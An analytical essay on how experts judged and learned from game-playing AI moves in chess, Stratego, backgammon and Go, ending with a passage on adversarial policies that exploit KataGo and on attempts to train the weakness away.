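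The table lists four of Deep Blue's moves in game 4, which it played as White. Scores are in pawns, and a positive score favours White. The two programs' scales are not identical.

| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's verdict | Deep Blue's score | Komodo 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.a3, a small pawn move | Extremely odd, without visible purpose | +0.39 | Same move, +0.13 |
| 23.Nc3, a knight move | Undoes earlier good work; White has "lost the thread" | +0.65 | Same move, +0.21 |
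| 24.b4, a pawn advance in front of White's own king | Very ugly and reckless | +0.56 | Same move, +0.13 |
| 26.b5, a further advance of that pawn | Inconsistent; White should have stayed passive | +0.57 | Prefers 26.Na4, +0.46 |

Komodo chose the same move as Deep Blue in three of the four positions and agreed with Nunn in the fourth. The third case is the most striking, because 24.b4 broke an elementary rule about keeping the king's shelter intact. Deep Blue spent more than nine minutes on it, longer than on any other move of the game. Komodo also chose it, after searching about four billion positions.

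This modestly vindicates Deep Blue. Komodo's scores are close to zero, so the moves kept a roughly level game level. Albert Silver also concedes that Deep Blue was in serious trouble later in the game, as one would expect if Nunn was broadly right that it was drifting. The article appeared on the website of ChessBase, which sells Komodo 8, and its author had good reason to be impressed with engines. Still, Nunn, a very strong player annotating at leisure, judged three moves to be errors when a much stronger player would also have made them.

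Nunn's reading of Deep Blue held up better in game 3. When the program moved its king into the corner on move 16, Nunn wrote that it could not find a constructive plan. The logs support him. Over the last four rounds of search, Deep Blue's top choice changed from one rook move to another, then to a pawn move, and finally to the king move, which it played when time ran out. An observer in awe of the program could have invented a deep reason for the king move. Komodo never ranked it among its top choices, though its evaluation of the position stayed about equal.

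Experts also misjudged whole positions. Early in game 3 against Deep Blue, most commentators thought Kasparov was clearly better, but Nunn saw only a slight edge and Komodo evaluates the position as equal. In game 5, the commentators and several well-known grandmasters expected Kasparov to win until Deep Blue attacked his king instead of stopping his advancing pawn, and forced a perpetual check. Schaeffer and Plaat report that these moves amazed many people.

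Kasparov's ideas about computers may have lost him the last game. On move 7 he allowed a well-known piece sacrifice, and he lost in 19 moves. According to Chess Programming Wiki, he knew the sacrifice was strong but expected the program to play something else. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two moves in the wrong order by mistake, and cite the horror on his face when he realised it. If the wiki is right, Kasparov was counting on Deep Blue to lack the human judgement he had credited it with in game 2.

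AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, with their long-term sacrifices, are weaker evidence on this point than Nunn's notes. The games show which moves beat another engine, but they include no record of a grandmaster calling a sacrifice bad and later having to retract that judgment.

### Bluffs that look too risky

A current example comes from Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. A piece's rank becomes visible only when it fights, and capturing the enemy flag wins. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by self-play for less than $8,000. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the research in September 2026.

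Before August 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He earned a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Players who studied the program's style told the researchers that much of it went against human judgement. It often put its flag in a back corner, which humans consider hard to defend, and placed valuable pieces at or near the front. It made some bluffs that humans think too risky, and took gambles that the players called arrogant, meaning disrespectful to the opponent. When it was behind, it stalled and pestered, which some thought rude. It also seemed "preternaturally lucky", with the right pieces always in the right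 places.

Sokota and colleagues credit these remarks to unnamed "players", and the remarks concern habits, not particular moves, so they are weaker evidence of misjudgement than Nunn's notes. The 15 wins also do not show that any one bluff was sound. Judging a bluff involves a further difficulty that chess and Go don't have, because whether it is sound depends on how often the player would have made the same move with a different piece.

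Suppose an unknown piece advances on a defender's piece. If the defender attacks it and it is a weak piece bluffing, the defender gains 1. If it is strong, the defender loses 3. Retreating costs nothing. When a share b of such advances are bluffs, attacking gains on average

$$b - 3(1-b) = 4b - 3$$

which is positive only if b is more than three quarters. An attacker can therefore bluff in up to three out of four of these advances without giving the defender a reason to attack. Someone used to opponents who bluff one time in four would call each extra bluff reckless, and could even catch a few of them, while the habit as a whole remained correct. In practice the right frequencies also depend on each other across the whole game, as Sokota and colleagues stress, and nobody can work them out at the board. An expert who sees one bluff doesn't have the information to judge it, however long the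 expert looks.

Ataraxos's apparent luck may have a similar explanation. It uses a separate network, trained on its own games, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it plays out about a thousand short continuations from such guesses. An opponent who guesses less well sees its gambles repeatedly succeed and thinks it is lucky.

### When reputation replaces judgement

By 1995 backgammon experts had changed how they settled disagreements with TD-Gammon. Tesauro reports that they trusted its rollouts virtually all the time, and that most of them accepted that its answer to Sylvester's 4-4 roll must be right. They accepted this before they saw why the play was good, then looked for the reason and began to revise their view of the 17 point to fit.

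This was sensible, because players already had reason to trust rollouts. They had spent years checking those of an older commercial program, Expert Backgammon, and found them reliable for choosing moves in most ordinary positions, though less reliable for decisions about doubling the stakes. Expert Backgammon did not even play at expert level, while TD-Gammon was much stronger and had nearly matched a former world champion in live play.

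How much an expert should defer to an engine depends on how often the engine errs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine plays 1,000 moves, 20 of them bad, and that an expert condemns 80% of the bad moves and 5% of the good ones. The expert then condemns 16 bad moves and 49 good ones, so about three quarters of the condemned moves are fine. If the engine instead plays 100 bad moves in 1,000, an expert with the same accuracy condemns 80 bad moves and 45 good ones, and is right almost two times out of three.

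Nunn's condemnations were a mixture of this kind. The calculation also shows that an expert who defers completely to the engine loses useful information. Even with the stronger engine, a condemned move has about a 25% chance of being bad, against 2% for an average move. The expert's doubt is usually wrong, but it is still the best available sign of where to look for a mistake. If Silver's account of game 1 is right, Kasparov's belief in the machine led him to take the oddness of its move as evidence that the move was clever.

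A program can also be overrated because of the opponents it faced. Before Ataraxos, DeepMind built DeepNash, a Stratego program that won 42 of its 50 counted games on an online platform in 2022. Sokota and colleagues argue that the best players had largely left the platform by then, and that those who remained did not know they were playing a program and so had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. Sokota's team was building a rival program and had an interest in making this argument, but later results support it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer.

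Experts who check a machine's play with another machine are limited by what the second machine can find. Nunn was convinced that Kasparov could have won game 4 of the 1997 match with the pawn move 51...d4, and he published this in 1998 after checking it with the best software he had. In 2014, Komodo 8 found that the rook move 52.Rh6 saves White. Deep Blue, whose play Nunn had called planless, had found the same rook move in 1997, in a little over two minutes, while it waited for Kasparov to play, and the move was in its logs. For 16 years, anyone who relied on a grandmaster and a good engine would have misjudged this position.

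## How far experts came to understand the moves afterwards

A rollout or a stronger engine can show that a move was good without explaining why. Backgammon players accepted TD-Gammon's answer to Sylvester's 4-4 first and looked for an explanation later. How much of an explanation experts eventually find varies greatly from game to game. The gap between having the right answer and understanding it is easiest to see in chess endgames with few pieces, where computers have worked out perfect play.

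### Endings with a complete answer

A chess tablebase records perfect play for every position with a given small set of pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from the end of the game. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two rules until they add nothing new, and the remaining positions are draws. The finished table shows for certain whether a move is sound, which no engine can do for a full game.

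In 1983 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built a table for the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. The five pieces have fewer than a billion possible positions, counting whose turn it is. Thompson proved that the two bishops generally win, although chess theory had held that the side with the knight could defend.

Some positions proven to be wins in this ending can still be drawn, because a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The ending has no pawns, so the stronger side has fifty moves to capture the knight or give checkmate, and some of the wins take longer than that.

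Verdicts on basic chess endings rarely change, much more rarely than opinions about openings. But computers have now solved every ending with seven or fewer pieces, including kings, and the results have overturned several verdicts. Endings with a rook against a bishop also held many surprises. They are hard for people, and engines still miss some of the wins when they play without the tables of solved positions.

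A player with the tablebase can judge any move in these endings at once. Understanding the move is harder, because the only reason available is that every alternative draws or takes longer to win. Nobody could memorize the tablebase, since Thompson's ending has tens of millions of entries even without illegal positions and mirror images. Players need a description that is short enough to remember and quick enough to use during a timed game. It would have to group positions by visible features, such as a knight cut off from its king, and a tablebase contains no such groups.

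John Nunn, the grandmaster who had found so little purpose in Deep Blue's moves, spent part of the 1990s writing descriptions of this kind. His three books, from 1992, 1994 and 1995, cover more than twenty types of ending that Thompson had solved. They explain at least some of the material in human terms, and Nunn finished the last one confident that more endings would be explained this way. Nunn, a former top-ten player, needed years to write them, even though he could look up a perfect answer to any question about a single move.

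### Pulling new ideas out of AlphaZero

No tablebase covers positions with twenty or thirty pieces, so researchers have studied engines' neural networks to find the reasons for their moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas that seemed to be missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

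To choose a move, the network first turns a position into long lists of numbers. One of the two layers the team worked with has 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a set of weights on these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, the team took positions that AlphaZero had searched and compared its preferred line with an inferior line from the same search. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

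$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{for every step } t$$

Here z_t⁺ is the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ is its numbers after t moves of the inferior one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy it. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Nobody specifies which idea to look for at any stage.

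This procedure produces many vectors, most of them useless because they represent things every player knows or apply to a single position. The team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version's expected score against the weaker is only about 0.61, so the ideas that separate them are ones AlphaZero learned late, when it was already very strong.

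The team then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. Dropping the concepts that failed this test removed 97.6% of them.

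The last filter was for novelty. The team fed grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived both filters.

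The novelty filter compares games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but seldom play it, because opponents steer away from it or because it is too risky with ten minutes left on the clock. Schut and colleagues similarly speculate that AlphaZero plays differently from people because it trains to play the best move, whereas human players also try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A move that AlphaZero would reject can therefore be more effective in a game between people.

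### Four grandmasters and their scores

Each grandmaster started with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, writing down a move and some of the thinking behind it. The team then showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines. Finally, the grandmasters worked on new puzzles from the same concepts. The team didn't tell them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and it assigned puzzles to the first and final rounds at random.

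| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report a gain of six percentage points for grandmaster 4, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16 rather than the one they report, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

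The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper reports. It gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But a total gain of 11 puzzles, spread over eight rises and two falls, can't produce a standard error that small. Even if the changes were as similar as whole numbers allow, the standard error would be about 0.32, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. That still suggests a real improvement, though from only four people, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

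The lack of a control group matters more. The grandmasters may simply have become better at AlphaZero's kind of puzzle, by learning that the natural move was usually wrong and that they should look for an odd one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but answer that top players already search routinely for unobvious ideas. That is a fair reply, but the results from the network student cast some doubt on it, because training on the positions of one concept also made the network better at random positions from AlphaZero's games. If concept training improved the network in general, it may well have done the same for the grandmasters. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions, as the control network did, would have helped to separate general improvement from learning the concepts.

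A puzzle also counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so its choice is a good guide, but no tablebase confirms it, and some positions may have had another move that was just as good. A grandmaster could therefore score higher by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose, without understanding the positions any better.

### An idea that one grandmaster picked up

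One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first, and it retreats to e3 after Black drives it away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The small difference between having Black's pawn on h6 and on h7 matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White is better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but lost if it is still on h7.

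In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to prepare a two-square advance of White's b-pawn, in front of White's own king. (Deep Blue had shocked Nunn with a similar pawn advance in 1997.) After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained quite clearly in written comments that the queen move prevents a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and leaves the queen better placed for the later pawn push, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

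The grandmaster could say why the move worked in that position, but it is harder to say what it has in common with the bishop move. Schut and colleagues admit that the shared idea is not immediately clear, and they describe it only vaguely, as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces. Among concepts that have human names, they found it was most strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing material. So the grandmaster may have learned to find such moves without anyone having put the general idea into words, which would be only a partial understanding.

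Scores did not rise for five of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in how hard the concepts were to teach and the puzzles to solve may have affected performance. Four puzzles per concept before teaching and four after are too few to separate these effects.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises a different doubt about the exercise, which is that the four players may have known the ideas already. It identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king is an old trick. In the bishop puzzle, it works because of one detail at the end of a long line, and a player who misses that detail will reject the right move despite understanding the concept. On this account, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate.

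I.e. the dispute is over whether AlphaZero has ideas that people lack or is just better at applying the ideas they share. The improvement on new puzzles favours the team, because seeing a few solved examples shouldn't make anyone a better calculator. But it could easily teach a player which lines deserve the effort of calculation, which is a modest thing to learn and hardly a new concept. My reading of the scores is

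 that they fit the modest account at least as well as the grander one.

### What professional Go players took from the engines

There is much more evidence from Go, because professionals have studied with engines every day since 2017 and their games are in databases. Most games begin with joseki, standard corner sequences that players have refined over generations to give both sides an even result. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked these sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, counting the first eight alternating moves in each corner as one pattern.

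The previously popular patterns fell sharply in use soon after the first strong Go engine became publicly available in February 2017. A pattern that had hardly ever appeared before then became the most popular, and its share rose to 18.7%. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns in any year had made up 8 to 13% of the total, but their share rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also computed a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

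Players made this change without any explanation from the engines, which give only a winning probability for each move and a likely continuation. The strongest players changed most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, against 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because stronger players are better at grasping what a suggestion means and how to play on afterwards. That may be so, but top players also have the most to gain from long hours of preparation, and copying a move often doesn't show that a player understands it. Players also began to spend less time during games on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, but anyone who had prepared at home would do this, whether they had understood the patterns or memorised them.

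Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tried to measure whether professionals play better. They took 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 and had KataGo choose a move in each position. A human move's quality is 100 minus the difference between KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning after its own move and after the human one. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the professional's gives 49%, the professional's move scores 97. Quality barely changed for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016.

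Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These moves had been coming later as the database grew, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier. Shin and colleagues suggest that the engines encouraged players to leave traditional paths, and that this may have improved their play.

Their regression supports that suggestion less than the paper's title implies. Before the engines, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Ordinary moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves still slightly worse. The team counts only one novel move among the 60 moves it examined in each game, so the extra half point of improvement adds less than 0.01 to the average, and nearly all the measured gain comes from ordinary moves.

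### Better judgement or better memory

Professionals may simply have memorised what engines play, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. The improvement remained when they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of human moves. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had left all known sequences, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. To test whether the new ideas came from the engines, they added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before 2016, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

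*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post by a competitive Go player, argues that these tests would work in chess but fail in Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, so a new position forces them to think, whereas Go players memorise corners. In the opening the corners barely affect each other and the centre is empty, so a board can be new as a whole but familiar in every part. In a recent practice game the player describes, the position at move 7 was not in an online database of 80,000 games. Yet through move 36, both sides had played only moves they had memorised for the local position.

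The same point weakens the test that removed KataGo's own choices. The player writes that in most opening positions ten or more moves are about equally good, and that experts know many of them from study. Someone who plays the engine's fourth choice from memory counts in the data as thinking independently.

Choi and colleagues' figures fit this objection well. If players draw on about twenty patterns for each of the four corners, they can make 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, ignoring the order of play. That is more than the number of games in the database, so play can be full of new positions while the corners become more alike. It also explains why the 600,000 added moves made little difference, since at 60 moves a game they amount to 10,000 games, too few to cover many of those combinations.

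The player also objects to the 60-move limit. A typical game runs to about 240 moves, but the later paper stops at move 60 because an earlier paper by members of the same team had found no improvement after that point. The player usually makes five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves and considers them less important than what comes later. In the player's view, a Go player would naturally conclude that professionals have improved at the part they can memorize but not at the rest.

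This goes too far, because finding no gain after move 60 is weak evidence that there was none. The post's appendix notes that winning chances are a poor measure of the size of a mistake. On an empty board, changing White's compensation by one point moves the winning chance given by the player's engine from 44% to 60%. In a game that one side is already winning, a one-point mistake barely changes it. Most games have a likely winner well before the end, so a real improvement in the late game could barely show in these data.

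The appendix also gives a way to convert the opening gain into points on the board. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, and an improvement of 0.6 percentage points on each adds up to 18 percentage points. On a nearly level board, that is worth about one point of territory. The conversion is crude, because winning chances don't add up exactly and engines differ in their estimates. But it suggests that professionals have gained about a point in the opening from ten thousand hours of study with engines, whether through understanding or memory.

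### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, then the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported this as the first human victory over the program, without mentioning the handicap in its headline or opening. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), a Korean report on the second game, more precisely describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with two stones.

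羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, puts the handicap at about 17 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during its opponent's turns, whereas Shin Jinseo had five hours and then 30 seconds a move.

He lost the first game badly. *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (강, 2026) reports that KataGo caught him early with an unexpected move. So ten years after move 37, an engine could still surprise the best human player in the opening, the phase professionals have studied most closely with engines. The two extra stones may be part of the reason, since they create positions that professionals rarely meet in their own games.

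He changed his plan for the second game. He steered into the flying dagger, one of the longest corner sequences in modern Go, which he had memorised. It fills a large part of the board early, leaving the engine less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, though he said afterwards that the pressure grew in the middle game and that at one point he thought he was losing. Two days later, he won the third game by 11.5 points.

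According to the Guangzhou report, when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, strong players assume that it has already worked out the consequences, so they avoid the fight and try to hold on to their lead. This is sensible for a player who starts 17 points ahead, but it means giving up sharp fighting, the one area where KataGo's developer says the best humans can still sometimes outcalculate the engines.

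The final margins give a rough idea of the remaining gap between Shin Jinseo and KataGo. Shin started about 17 points ahead, and KataGo won back all of them in the first game, about 12 in the second, and between 5 and 6 in the third. Players who are ahead often give up points for safety, which makes Shin's two wins look closer than they were. Even so, after a decade of engine study, the world's best player still needed a large head start against an engine that had 20 seconds to think.

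## Moves that win without being correct

Shin Jinseo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in 2026. Some years earlier, a strong amateur had beaten it repeatedly on level terms, using a plan that an ordinary club player could have refuted. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo also depended on a move that appears from later analysis to fail against the right reply. Both Lee and the amateur won with moves that worked even though they were unsound. Lee found his move during a game he was losing, while the amateur copied his strategy from a program that had trained only against KataGo.

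### Lee Sedol's wedge

Lee had already lost the match before the fourth game on 13 March 2016. Playing White, he took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, planning to break into it late. Redmond thought Lee had been trying this plan without success since the second game (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

Lee's 78th move was a wedge, a stone on L11 in the one-point gap between black stones on K11 and M11. It threatened to split the wall AlphaGo had built across the centre, which could have let White's stones inside escape or capture part of the wall. If AlphaGo had replied on L10, directly below the wedge, the white stone would have had only one empty point beside it, and Black could have captured it on the next move. AlphaGo replied on K10, which left the stone two empty points. Lee's next stone, on M10, joined his stones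 on the right and closed off M11 from below. By move 92 commentators thought he was ahead.

Hassabis posted that AlphaGo's mistake in game 4 came at move 79, when it still put its chance of winning at 70% (Tracy, *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*). The estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of very poor moves. Lee won by resignation after 180 moves (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016).

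David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, told the press that a program that improves through self-play has holes in its knowledge, and that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", according to a statement printed by beSUCCESS. Aja Huang discussed possible causes in a lecture that June, which Universiteit Leiden's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) also covers. Notes on the video, in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, list two from Huang's slide, each with a question mark. The right answer to the wedge may have been too deep for the search to find, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. Huang said the latest version now answered the wedge correctly, apparently because of further training.

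The wedge's prior of 1 in 10,000 may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for it, but not why it replied badly. By move 79 the wedge was already on the board, and AlphaGo misjudged the current position, much as some commentators in Seoul had misjudged move 37.

Gu Li reportedly called the wedge a divine move. Redmond called it "really brilliant" on the day, but by the next day had decided that it "didn't actually work". Others had doubted it from the start. One player in apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) noted that Myungwan Kim and Haylee, two professionals commenting for the American Go Association, had found no way to make it work if Black answered correctly.

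Engines have since supported the doubters, though the first test was less clear-cut. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* describes a Go player's experiment with the open-source program Leela Zero. In about five million simulations, the engine never considered the wedge for White. When the player put it on the board, Leela Zero gave the same replies as AlphaGo, including K10, until move 83. The player then had the engine play both sides, with two million simulations per move, and White did not win.

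If that is right, K10 was an inferior reply but not a losing one, and AlphaGo lost because it made further mistakes. The experiment is weak evidence, since one engine played both sides and had just missed White's most dangerous move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), which reviews the game with the stronger KataGo, reaches the same main conclusion, that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead as Black after the wedge.

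Move 78 could not save White's position against perfect play, but it was probably the best practical choice. In a position that is lost under perfect play, no move can worsen the result, so the definition of a sound move doesn't distinguish a clever try from a hopeless one. Moves still differ in how hard it is for the opponent to find the winning reply. In the same thread, Solomon argued that it was unfair to call the wedge a bluff, because someone who plays a trick move isn't trying to play the best one, whereas Lee probably had nothing better.

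Around the time he retired in 2019, Lee himself credited his win largely to a bug in AlphaGo's response to his "tricky" play, Courthouse News reported. In a longer version of the remark, in Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires*, he said that the Chinese program Fine Art still had a bug of this kind. It hardly ever lost to humans, even when it gave them two stones, but when it did, it lost "in a strange way".

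Two days after the wedge, AlphaGo benefited from a dubious move of its own. In game 5, an exchange it made at move 58 let one of its groups die, and people watching wondered if it had blundered again. Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated winning chances had hardly changed. He thought the exchange foolish for a player seeking the best move, but AlphaGo was not behind, and the dead stones later helped it at the bottom of the board. The exchange also seems to have affected Lee. At move 79 he retreated to safety where, in Fan's opinion, he would have pushed into the centre nine times out of ten. Fan mainly blames Lee's sense of superiority after his gains on the left. AlphaGo's search had no model of Lee's mood, so the exchange's effect on him was luck.

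### Training an opponent against one program

Lee found one of AlphaGo's weaknesses by thinking at the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to find weaknesses in KataGo. They knew that some had to exist. One argument for this, given in a University of Alberta talk (2024), is that when a top program plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others, whereas perfect play would give the same result every time. It was less clear that anyone could find a weakness easily, because self-play should already have eliminated the obvious ones.

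Their attacker began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. A normal engine looks ahead by assuming that its opponent will play as it would itself, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Wang and colleagues started the attacker against early versions of KataGo, then moved on to later ones and then to ones that searched more, because a random player would lose every game to the full program and learn slowly.

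The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training for 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The rules used in computer Go count every stone on the board as alive when both players pass, even stray stones that humans would agree to remove as dead. KataGo passed while the attacker still had such stones in KataGo's territory, so that territory did not count. The Alberta talk fairly calls this an implementation bug, and we learn little from it about how well KataGo judges positions.

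Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, which left its playing strength about the same, and trained a new attacker. This one won by a stranger method. It makes a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a chain that closes into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. As the ring runs out of empty points, KataGo leaves it undefended until the attacker can capture all of it, and KataGo loses so many stones that it loses the game.

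Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, but at that setting it lost 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. With ten million visits per move, it still lost 72%. Search helps only partly, presumably because the same network guides it, and that network misjudges the ring in every line of play until the capture is close.

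Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent for a particular player does better than perfect play on both sides would allow:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here u(σ, π) is the average result of opponent σ against player π, and v is the result under perfect play. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the players take Black equally often, then v is 0.5. The ring attacker's 95.7% win rate therefore means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.457, out of a maximum of 0.5. A player who moves at random would also have an exploitability close to 0.5, so the measure doesn't show how hard it is to find an opponent that wins. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also reported the computing that the ring attacker took, which was less than 14% of what had gone into KataGo.

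### Why the attacker loses to amateurs

The attacker that beats KataGo loses to most amateurs. By the Elo formula, its 95.7% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 540 points. KataGo is well above the best humans, so the attacker should be far stronger than any human. The prediction is wrong because Elo places all players on one scale, while here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and most amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues write that they did not expect to find such a circle involving a program as strong as KataGo, because earlier research had argued that games like Go contain fewer of them as players get stronger.

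The attacker never had to learn ordinary Go, because it trained only against KataGo and was rewarded for any way of winning. Its plan works only if the opponent ignores the danger to the ring. An amateur who counts the empty points beside the ring can see the danger and save the stones, leaving the attacker in a poor position that it hasn't learned to play.

People can also learn to use the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo consistently without computer help during play. The same pattern beat other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had not trained against. The exploit is unusual among those discovered by machines because a human can understand it, carry it out and explain it to a beginner. It is much easier to teach than AlphaZero's chess concepts, which four grandmasters learned only in part.

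### Attempts to close the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to train against the ring by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing rings. The resulting networks no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether the networks had learned to handle rings in general or only the ones they had trained on. They continued training the old attacker against the new KataGo, using 8% as much computing as the defence had. With only a slight variation on its old plan, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%.

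Researchers also found a different kind of exploit, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and in the meantime a dead group of the attacker's has come back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives the moves it forbids as input. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

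For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. Then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it kept beating the older ones. But the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program.

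The table collects these results. The amount of search differs between rows, so it does not rank the defences.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
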